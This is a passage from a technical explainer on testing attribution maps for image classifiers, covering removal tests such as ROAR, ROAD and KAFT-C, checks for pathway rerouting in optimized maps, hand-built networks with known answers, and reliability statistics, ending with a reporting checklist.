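The next table shows how much this helps on CIFAR-10. A smoothed version of integrated gradients ranks the pixels, and the test replaces the highest-ranked half. The network's accuracy on complete images is 84.5%. The generated fill comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator.

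| Fill | Original network | Retrained network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | 14.7 | 75.0 | 60.3 |
| Neighbours plus noise | 45.6 | 67.5 | 21.9 |
| Generated | 66.6 | 70.7 | 4.2 |

The difference between the networks is an estimate of the effect of unfamiliar images. Filling from the neighbours reduces this difference by almost two thirds. The retrained network also does better with the fixed colour than with the neighbour fill, as one would expect if it uses the mask to predict the class.

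The generated fill does even better by this measure, but Rong and colleagues advise against it. The generator needs its own training and tuning, performs poorly when most of the image is missing, and can invent details, such as the new markings it gave a dog in one picture.

They then compared the rankings of eight attribution methods using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. With a fixed colour, the correlation between the rankings from the original and the retrained networks was only 0.15 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.09 when the least important were. With the neighbour fill, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.94. This supports skipping the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds with ROAR to 33.3 seconds with ROAD.

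The neighbour fill also made the two removal orders agree better on CIFAR-10, where the correlation without retraining rose from 0.01 to 0.58. On Food-101, a dataset of larger photographs of dishes, the same correlation fell from 0.32 with a fixed colour to −0.03. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease, although −0.03 means that the two orders don't agree at all. They point out that the curves on this dataset are often so close that small differences change the ranking, and that perfect agreement may not be desirable because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones.

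The version of ROAD that Domeniconi and colleagues used averages the difference between the two orders over 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. This gives one number per map but hides any disagreement between the orders.

Neighbour filling also treats scattered and compact maps differently. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so if a map marks isolated pixels, the fill restores them almost exactly and the score hardly falls, but if it marks a whole region, the fill leaves a smooth patch. A fine-grained map can therefore do badly even if it marks the right pixels. Consistent with this, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports that ROAD shares ROAR's bias towards blurry maps.

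### Leaving patches out

A vision transformer doesn't need a fill. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, so a test can drop some of the tokens. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides its filters across the whole image, so every position needs a value.

Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size to ResNet-50, and dropped the tokens instead of blacking out the patches. ViT-S mostly kept its predictions even when large parts of the image were missing. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. The removal test also worked as it should. Predictions changed fastest when patches were removed according to the network's own LIME maps, and next fastest with the maps of a ViT-S trained from a different start. Using the ResNet's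 maps or random maps had little effect.

This remedy requires no extra computation, and a transformer runs faster with fewer tokens. But it works only at the scale of the patches, here 16 × 16 pixels. A developer has to combine the map's values within each patch, so the test can't compare the fine details of two maps.

A convolutional network can learn to handle missing patches. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out at random, and the removal test could then distinguish the network's explanation maps from random ones. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

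Unlike ROAR, this kind of training needs only one network for all attribution methods and all shares of removed pixels. Because the patches are random, the network also can't learn to infer the class from their pattern, as it can in ROAR. However, the attribution maps have to come from the newly trained network, so the results don't carry over to a network already in use.

### Small adversarial changes

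Another approach is to keep every mixture very close to the original image. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, replace the reference image with an adversarial version of the photograph. They make it with the fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel a small, fixed distance in the direction that increases the network's error:

x* = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

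Here L is the network's loss for the original class and ε is the size of the change. The test starts from x* and restores the original pixels in the order the map ranks them, most important first. It is an insertion test with x* as the reference, and every mixture along the path looks like the photograph.

They chose a small change to all pixels because large changes to a few pixels would shift the image further from the training data. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, didn't change their results. They compared 16 attribution methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network. In their results, their test was the only one to pass all their checks with control maps, and SmoothGrad was the best method.

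That result contradicts ROAR, where SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking, and the way the adversarial image is constructed may explain why. For the linear classifier f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ and the image (0.9, 0.6) from the earlier example, the adversarial image that lowers the score with ε = 0.05 is (0.85, 0.55). Restoring pixel 1 raises the score by 0.05 and restoring pixel 2 raises it by 0.10, so the best map ranks pixel 2 first. The increase for pixel i is always ε times the absolute value of its weight, regardless of the pixel's value. For a linear model, the best map is therefore the absolute value of the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad gives the same ranking if it also ignores the sign. Fong and Vedaldi's objection that such a map is the same for every image applies here too.

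In deep networks the advantage is less exact, but the test still uses the gradient to make its reference, so it measures which pixels the network is sensitive to near the original image. Also, although an adversarial image is close to the original in pixel values, the network's internal activations for it may be far from those for real photographs.

Nielsen and colleagues also object to an earlier test, c-Eval, which applies an adversarial change only to the most important pixels. The change was computed for the whole image and may not work when only part of it is applied. The same objection applies to the mixtures between x and x*. Their alternative, EvalAttAI, repeatedly adds a small multiple of the explanation map to the image, without removing pixels, and records how quickly accuracy falls. The plain gradient did best, as they had expected. But for a small step of a given length, a score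 changes fastest along its gradient, so this result is weak evidence that the gradient is the better explanation.

### Fine-tuning the last layer: KAFT-C

The most recent of these remedies, from *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026), updates only a small part of the network. The paper starts from ROAR's surprising result that integrated gradients does worse than a random ranking, and explains it largely by negative attributions.

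A pixel can support a class and still get a negative attribution. Suppose a model has two classes, "kite" (the bird) and "vulture", each with a logit of 1 and so a probability of 0.5. The outline of a wing adds 0.5 to the kite logit and 2 to the vulture logit. The logits become 1.5 and 3, and the probability of "kite" falls to 0.18. The wing therefore gets a negative attribution for "kite", although it raises the kite logit. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so the wing stays in the image. The new network that ROAR trains on these images learns to recognize kites by the wing, so its accuracy stays high.

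Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. Their test, KAFT-C (keep and fine-tune the classification head), has four steps:

1. Compute maps for 10% of the training images, and for the test images.
2. Keep the top-ranked share of the pixels and replace the rest with the reference.
3. Train only the network's last layer on these images, and leave all the earlier layers as they were.
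4. Measure the accuracy on test images altered in the same way. Higher is better.

This uses a tenth of the images and a tenth of the training rounds, which makes it about 100 times as fast as retraining from scratch. A companion test, |RAFT-C|, removes the pixels with the largest absolute attributions and fine-tunes the last layer in the same way. The overall score is the area between the two accuracy curves.

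All the experiments use images. The small ones cover MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and the large ones use ImageNet with ResNet50 and Swin-T, a transformer. These are the overall scores on ImageNet, where higher is better:

| Method | ResNet50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
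| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated gradients does well on ResNet50 but hardly better than a random ranking on Swin-T. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradient may be close to zero along most of the fade, or that the contributions of different pixels may cancel. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², a fade from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives both inputs an attribution of zero, because the inputs stay equal and the gradient is therefore zero throughout. The map is complete, since its attributions sum to the change in f, which is zero, but changing either input alone would change the score.

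The main argument for the method is that it ranks integrated gradients first in the small experiments, as theory predicts. This assumes that the theory holds for real networks, which is one of the things a test should check. Integrated gradients also has an advantage because it uses the same reference as the test. Cai and colleagues defend this choice and criticize ROAD for using a different fill, because they think a map only makes sense relative to its reference. That argument holds for checking a single map, but not for comparing methods.

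The fixed fill also leaves the mask visible. Training only the last layer limits how much a network can learn from the mask, because the earlier layers can't adapt to detect mask shapes. The mask could still leak information, and training a network on the masks alone, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, would test this directly.

### When each remedy is worth its cost

If a transformer accepts missing patches, leaving patches out is the best choice, since it takes no extra computation and needs no reference image. Filling in the removed pixels is necessary only if the explanation maps differ in details smaller than a patch.

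For a convolutional network that is already in use, ROAD is the sensible first test, because it takes seconds and leaves the network unchanged. A developer should run it in both removal orders and report both results. If the methods rank the same way in both, full retraining is unlikely to be worth the compute, because the retrained and original networks agreed closely when tested with ROAD's fill. If the rankings differ, the next step is KAFT-C, preferably with a reference that none of the methods used.

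A developer who hasn't trained the network yet should train it partly on images with random patches missing. This adds little to the training and makes later removal tests more reliable. It may change the network's accuracy on complete images, which is easy to check before committing to it.

ROAR is worth the computation when the question is about the data, such as whether a region of a medical scan contains enough information for any network to make a diagnosis. The dataset should be small enough to train on dozens of times, and the fill should hide the mask. Adversarial changes require only one extra gradient per image, but they are suitable only for finding which pixels the network is most sensitive to near the original photograph.

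## Checking that a high score means what it seems to

Some attribution methods, such as AHA and MDA, optimize their maps for the insertion and deletion tests. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimized maps for these tests as far as they could, to find out whether a map can get a very high insertion score for the wrong reasons.

### Optimizing the insertion score directly

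Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches for five soft masks per image, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of it. For a mask α that should keep a share s of the image's P pixels, it minimizes

−f(α ⊙ x + (1 − α) ⊙ r) + 0.1 · |Σ αᵢ − s·P|

where f is the logit of the predicted class. The first term rewards a high score, and the second penalizes a mask that keeps more or less than its share. EQO starts with the smallest mask, and each larger mask can only add to the one before, so the masks form a path from the reference to the image. The map is the average of the five masks. A pixel that is fully visible in all of them gets a value of 1, and one that first appears in the 50% mask gets 0.6.

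EQO's search uses a new random colour as the reference at every step, which keeps it from fitting its masks to one background. The insertion and deletion tests use a constant reference of zeros. On 3,000 ImageNet images with ResNet50, EQO scored 0.849 on insertion, against 0.563 for Grad-CAM and 0.566 for the best of the other existing methods.

Two things about the result look suspicious even without further checks. The maps are fragmented, and on 100 images with VGG16 the largest connected piece held only 2.4% of the top-ranked fifth of the pixels. EQO also had the worst deletion score of all the methods on ResNet50, 0.207 against 0.139 for Grad-CAM. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't reveal the problem, because EQO still ranks first, with 0.642 against 0.424 for Grad-CAM.

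Zhang and McMillan call the problem pathway rerouting. The mixture gets a high score for the right class, but through internal features that the network hardly used for the original photograph. They test for it in three ways.

### An all-black image

The first check, which comes from an earlier method called FGVis, starts from a completely black image. The attribution method optimizes its masks for each class in turn, except the one the network already predicts for the black image, which gives 999 trials on an ImageNet network. A trial counts against the method if the network's top prediction for the final mixture is the requested class.

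The reference in this check is zero after the network's usual preprocessing, which is normally the average colour of the training images. If the reference were black like the image, every mask would produce the same black image. Because the two colours differ, a mask can create a pattern in shades between them, and any evidence in the mixture must come from that pattern.

EQO produced the requested class in 92.8% of the trials with AlexNet, 97.1% with ResNet50 and 100% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. It can therefore create evidence for almost any class from an image that contains none. The check doesn't measure how much of the insertion score on a real photograph comes from evidence created this way, and it is useful only for methods that optimize a mask towards a class.

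### Switching off the original channels

The second check tests whether the mixtures depend on the same parts of the network as the photograph. It uses the last block of feature maps before the classifier, which has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50.

1. Record the probability of the predicted class on the original image.
2. Switch off each channel in turn, find the one whose loss lowers the probability most, and leave it off.
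3. Repeat until the probability is at most half its original value.
4. Run the insertion test with all these channels switched off.
5. Divide the result by the ordinary insertion score. The ratio is called ρ.

A ρ of 0.4 means that 40% of the insertion score remains when these channels are off. EQO's ρ was 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50, while the other methods in the main comparison ranged from 0.357 to 0.424 on VGG16 and from 0.382 to 0.458 on ResNet50. The original photograph loses at least half its probability when the channels are off, so EQO's mixtures depend on them less than the photograph does.

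As a control, Zhang and McMillan switched off the same number of randomly chosen channels in VGG16, and every method kept almost all of its score. They also repeated the check on VGG16 with each combination of three layers and three stopping points, and EQO had the highest ρ in all nine.

Some of the difference may also arise because EQO maximizes the logit, while the insertion score uses the probability, which barely changes when the logit is already high. For example, if the original channels supply 7 of a mixture's 12 logit points and the only other class has a logit of 0, switching them off lowers the probability only from nearly 1 to 0.993, so ρ would be close to 1. A high ρ therefore shows that the mixture doesn't need the original channels, but it may still use them. Running the check on logits as well would help to show whether it does.

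### How far the activations drift

The third check compares the network's activations on each mixture with its activations on the original image. At the last block of VGG16, the mean squared difference was 3.62 for EQO and 0.57 for Grad-CAM++. On ResNet50, the values were 1.49 and 0.50.

Activations change along every insertion path because most of the image is missing at first, so the drift is informative only when compared with that of other methods. It also has to be read together with the insertion score, because rerouting is a concern when the activations drift far and the score is still high. Zhang and McMillan also measured the cosine similarity between the activations, and describe EQO's similarity as lower than that of the comparison methods, but integrated gradients had a lower similarity than EQO on both networks (0.260 against 0.344 on VGG16). The insertion score of integrated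 gradients on VGG16 was only 0.098, so its mixtures were unfamiliar to the network and scored low.

### ClipGrad

The remedy, ClipGrad, changes the search for the masks but not the network. The search backpropagates gradients through every layer. At each internal unit, ClipGrad sets the gradient to zero if following it would move the unit's activation further from its value on the original image.

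Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 on the original image and 3 on the current mixture. ClipGrad blocks a step that would raise the activation and allows one that would lower it. If the activation on the mixture is 1, ClipGrad does the reverse. This version, called Value Matching, is equivalent to adding a penalty of |g| · |h̃ − h| to the loss for each unit, where g is the unit's gradient, h its original activation and h̃ its activation on the mixture. The gradient of the penalty has the same size as g, so it cancels g when the step leads away from h and doubles it when the step leads back.

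A looser version, Inactivated Binary Matching, blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the original image. The table shows the results on ResNet50. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE have no entry for the black image because Zhang and McMillan didn't run that check on them.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ | Activation drift | Class produced from a black image |
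|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.335 | 0.817 | |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | 0.505 | |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 | 0.588 | |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 1.494 | 97.1% |
| EQO with Value Matching | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.412 | 0.1% |
| EQO with Inactivated Binary Matching | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 | 0.415 | 0.1% |

With Value Matching, EQO's lead over Grad-CAM shrinks from 0.286 to 0.027. Most of the lead probably came from rerouting, although the constraint may also have blocked some legitimate improvements. The low drift is expected because ClipGrad is designed to keep the activations close to their original values. The return of ρ to the normal range is better evidence that ClipGrad works, because it doesn't optimize ρ.

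A third version, which blocks only decreases below the original activation, shows why one check isn't enough. On VGG16 its ρ was 0.424, close to that of the ordinary methods, but it produced the requested class from a black image in 95.2% of trials.

### How far these checks reach

Zhang and McMillan acknowledge several limits. No value of ρ marks the point where a map becomes unfaithful, so their measures can rank methods but can't certify any of them as faithful. The choice of channels depends on the layer and the stopping point, and switching channels off can put the network into an unnatural state. Replacing the channels with their average values instead gave ratios above 1, which are hard to interpret. All the experiments used classifiers that give each image a single label.

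The results were also less clear on the vision transformer DeiT-Small, where the second check masks patches instead of switching off channels. EQO's ratio was 0.453, slightly lower than the 0.462 for Haddad and colleagues' soft local completeness. The black-image check still separated EQO from its constrained version, at 99.5% against 0.1%.

Changing the reference doesn't reveal rerouting either. When Zhang and McMillan made and tested the maps with a blurred reference instead of zeros, EQO's lead over Value Matching on VGG16 grew from 0.194 to 0.260. They think ROAD's neighbour fill might limit the problem, but haven't tested it.

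Ordinary methods, including Extremal Perturbation, showed no sign of rerouting. Extremal Perturbation also optimizes a mask, but its ρ on VGG16 was 0.368. The checks matter most for methods that optimize the test itself, and Zhang and McMillan's comparison didn't include AHA, MDA or SEAMS.

### A network with weights set by hand

Another way to check a test is to run it on a network whose correct maps we know. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that synthetic images aren't enough for this. They trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images while using only the objects at the edge, so a map that marked all the objects would have been wrong.

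They therefore set a network's weights by hand. Each image shows several patches of different colours on a dark background, and the network must identify the colour that covers the most pixels. Each colour's logit is its pixel count. A pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability, and a pixel of any other patch lowers it, so the correct map has a known sign at every patch pixel.

The network recognizes a colour with ordinary ReLU units. The expression

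sᵢ(v) = ReLU(ReLU(v − i) − ReLU(v − i − 1))

gives 1 for any whole number v above i and 0 otherwise. To recognize the value 5, the network computes s₄(v) − s₅(v), which is 0 for v = 4, 1 for v = 5 and 0 again for v = 6. It does this for the red, green and blue values of each pixel, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU once more. The outcome is 1 only if all three values match.

To imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar images, Zhang and colleagues made a second version with extra channels that respond to any colour except those of the patches and the background. These channels have random connections to the part of the network that counts pixels, so an unfamiliar colour changes the counts arbitrarily.

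Tests with known answers show how much a small error in the reference can matter. Zhang and colleagues scored each map from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the correct pixels, and counted scores below 0.5 as failures. Integrated gradients failed with a black reference but passed with the true background colour, whose red, green and blue values were all 20 out of 255. The two colours look almost the same, but this network is unusually sensitive to such differences because each of its detectors responds to a single exact colour.

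### Why the tests agree with the truth only in part

Zhang and colleagues then ranked attribution methods by how well their maps matched the correct pixels and compared that ranking with the rankings from insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n, the test that correlates attributions with score changes for random groups of pixels. These are the rank correlations, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical:

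| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The rows differ only because of distribution shift, since the two networks do the same job on the original images. The shift harms insertion most, which fits Picard and colleagues' finding that most of insertion's score comes from mixtures far from the training data. The 0.02 is probably worse than a real result would be, because a trained network doesn't respond at random to every new colour.

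Distribution shift plays no part in the second row. A likely reason for that result is that the probability gets close to its maximum long before all the relevant pixels have been inserted. Suppose an image has 40 red, 30 blue and 20 green pixels. On the background alone, each colour has a logit of 0, so red has a probability of 0.33, which rises to 0.987 after five red pixels are inserted. A map that marks only ten of the red pixels and leaves the rest in random order therefore gets nearly the best possible insertion curve. Ten pixels are enough for the answer, but the correct map contains all 40 red pixels.

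In a simpler setting, where a network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30, insertion and deletion agreed with the truth almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98. The usual tests don't work on this network because removing 30 white pixels leaves the output unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues changed one pixel at a time and counted the steps at which the output changed. Since the output changes exactly when a white pixel does, the adapted tests count the correct pixels directly and were almost certain to agree with the truth.

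A hand-made network is most useful for rejecting a method. If a method fails on one, we can't claim that it works on all networks of that type. Passing is much weaker evidence that the method works on trained networks, and the designs so far don't cover transformers.

### Reliability tests borrowed from psychology

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, also tried known answers first, but they could get them only for very simple models, and the results didn't carry over to more complex ones. They then turned to psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, where researchers also have to judge tests without knowing the true value of what they measure. A valid test must be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, but a reliable test can still be consistently wrong.

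In their analogy, the network is the person being examined, the attribution methods are the tests, and each image is an examiner who gives all the tests. They measure three kinds of reliability:

- **Inter-rater reliability** is how far the images agree on the ranking of the attribution methods. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. If the images disagree half as much as chance would predict, α is 0.5.
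- **Inter-method reliability** is how far the scores of different attribution methods rise and fall together from image to image.
- **Internal consistency** is how far different metrics agree about the same method's maps.

They applied these to two metrics, using a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first metric was the area over the perturbation curve, replacing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. The second was the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the change in the score when only that pixel is replaced, calculated for 100 pixels per image. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours, and compared four attribution methods with an edge detector and, for the perturbation curves, with random pixel orders.

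Tomsett and colleagues found that the scores varied widely between images and were sensitive to details of the implementation. The metrics were unreliable for single maps and didn't measure the same property, so rankings of attribution methods based on them can be untrustworthy.

This result comes from one small network and low-resolution images, but for single maps it agrees with the low alphas that Walker and colleagues reported for insertion and deletion on ImageNet. Averages over many images can still be useful. If method A beats method B on 55% of images, ten thousand images will show A's lead clearly, but A is only slightly more likely than B to do better on the next photograph. A developer who wants to explain one decision needs a comparison that is reliable for a single image.

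Low inter-method reliability is weaker evidence against a metric than low agreement on the ranking. Two methods' scores are correlated across images if some images are hard for both. But if one method does well on large objects and another on textures, their scores should vary separately, even under a perfect metric.

### Reliable scores from mosaics

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (FAccT 2024), Fresz, Loercher and Huber applied the first two reliability tests to metrics that don't mix an image with a reference. They put four photographs into a 2 × 2 mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes. A good map for the target class should put its positive attributions on the two target photographs, and precision is the share that falls there. For methods that also give negative attributions, further scores measure how much of the negative attribution falls on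 the other two photographs.

The tests covered eight attribution methods on ResNet50 and VGG11, but methods that produce no negative attributions were left out for scores that need them. One set of mosaics combined tabby cats with sports cars, another combined two similar-looking breeds of mountain dog, and a third contained 10,000 mosaics from all ImageNet classes.

For precision with ResNet50, α was 0.88 on cats and cars and 0.71 on ImageNet. With VGG11 it stayed below 0.6. The rankings were more consistent when the network could tell the classes apart more easily. These values are higher than those for insertion and deletion, but the comparison is only rough because the studies used different networks and different sets of maps.

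Most correlations between the scores of different methods were below 0.8. Some came close to 1 on the mountain dogs, where the scores were poor because the network could hardly tell the breeds apart. Fresz and colleagues conclude that attribution methods tend to succeed independently of one another but sometimes fail together.

The high α doesn't show which method is best, because no method did well on every score. B-cos, a type of network that produces its own maps, did well on precision, but its score for placing negative attributions correctly was close to 0 because it gives hardly any. Fresz and colleagues also concede that a map marking a single pixel on the right photograph would score perfectly. The scores would be perfectly reliable in that case, because they would rank that map first on every image, even though it would explain almost nothing.

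### A run order with controls

These results suggest doing the checks in an order that catches the cheap mistakes first.

1. **Fix the settings.** Before computing any scores, choose the images, the class to explain, logits or probabilities, the number of pixels per step and at least three reference images. At least one reference should be one that none of the methods uses to make its maps.
2. **Score the end-points.** Record f(x) and f(r) for every image and reference. If the reference already gets a high score for the class, the curves have little room to separate the methods. For methods that satisfy completeness, also compare the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(r).
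3. **Run the controls.** Score several random rankings for each image, and the map from an edge detector. In single-mixture tests, add a nearly flat map, since such maps can beat real methods on Average Drop.
4. **Compute both curves.** Run insertion and deletion for every map with every reference, and keep the whole curves as well as the areas.
5. **Compare the methods image by image.** Calculate the differences, their uncertainty and Krippendorff's alpha.
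6. **Look for reversals.** Note every pair of methods that changes places when the reference or the test changes.
7. **Test the winners for rerouting.** If a leading method optimizes a mask or was trained on the test, run the black-image check and compute ρ.

The random ranking should have the same resolution as the map it is compared with. Grad-CAM ranks large cells, so randomly ordered patches of that size are a fairer control for it than randomly ordered pixels.

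The fifth step uses differences because images vary much more than methods do. Here are invented insertion areas for two methods on five images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Method B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Method A does better on every image, and the standard error of the average difference is only 0.004. Separate error bars on the two averages would make the methods look indistinguishable, because the standard error of A's average is 0.13, more than three times the gap between the methods. With real data, a simple way to get an interval for the average difference is to draw many samples of the images with replacement, compute the average difference in each, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of those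 averages.

Zhang and McMillan's transformer results show the same effect. The 95% interval for the patch version of ρ was 0.347 to 0.381 for one existing method and 0.381 to 0.413 for EQO with Value Matching. Although these intervals touch, the interval for the difference between the methods on the same images was 0.018 to 0.048, which excludes zero.

An interval of this kind covers only the variation from the choice of images, not from the reference, the step size or the network, so a result with a narrow interval can reverse when the reference changes.

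### What to report

A reader can interpret a map or a test result only if its author has stated these choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, ends with a proposed ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps and a worked example for integrated gradients on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

| Item | What to report | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its training, and the score being explained | Logit of the predicted class |
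| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any smoothing, clipping or rescaling of the map | Single pixels |
| 3 | The reference image, or the distribution it comes from | Blurred copy, with a blur of 30 pixels |
| 4 | What it means for a feature to be missing | The reference's value replaces it |
| 5 | The path or sampling scheme | Straight fade with 200 steps |
| 6 | The axioms the method does and doesn't satisfy | Completeness, linearity, symmetry and three others |
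| 7 | Approximation error, number of samples and random seeds | Error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps |
| 8 | Whether the map changes when the network's weights or the training labels are randomized | Passed when the layers were randomized one after another |
| 9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Insertion area of 0.74, and a stability score of 0.18 for small changes to the image |
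| 10 | Known problems that apply to this setting | Gradients that vanish, and unfamiliar mixtures along the fade |

The checklist covers how the map was made in much more detail than how it was tested. The insertion area of 0.74 in the example could be excellent or ordinary, because the example doesn't give the test's reference, the step size, the number of images, a deletion area or the score of a random ranking. It also leaves out how the map was processed for display, which is part of the second item.

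For tests that mix an image with a reference, a report should therefore add:

- whether the curves use logits or probabilities, and for which class
- the reference for each test, and which methods also used it to make their maps
- the number of pixels per step, the treatment of ties, and the software version
- the average of f(x) and of f(r)
- insertion and deletion areas separately, next to those of the random ranking
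- the number of images, how they were chosen, and intervals for the differences between methods
- every reversal between references or tests
- the results of the black-image check and ρ for any method that optimizes its masks or was trained on the test

A short report, with invented numbers, might read: "On 2,000 random validation images, method A had an insertion area of 0.61 with a blurred reference, method B had 0.58, and random patches had 0.41. The difference between A and B was 0.03 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.04). With a black reference, the difference was −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00)." Both methods do much better than random patches with the blurred reference, but A's lead over B depends on that reference.
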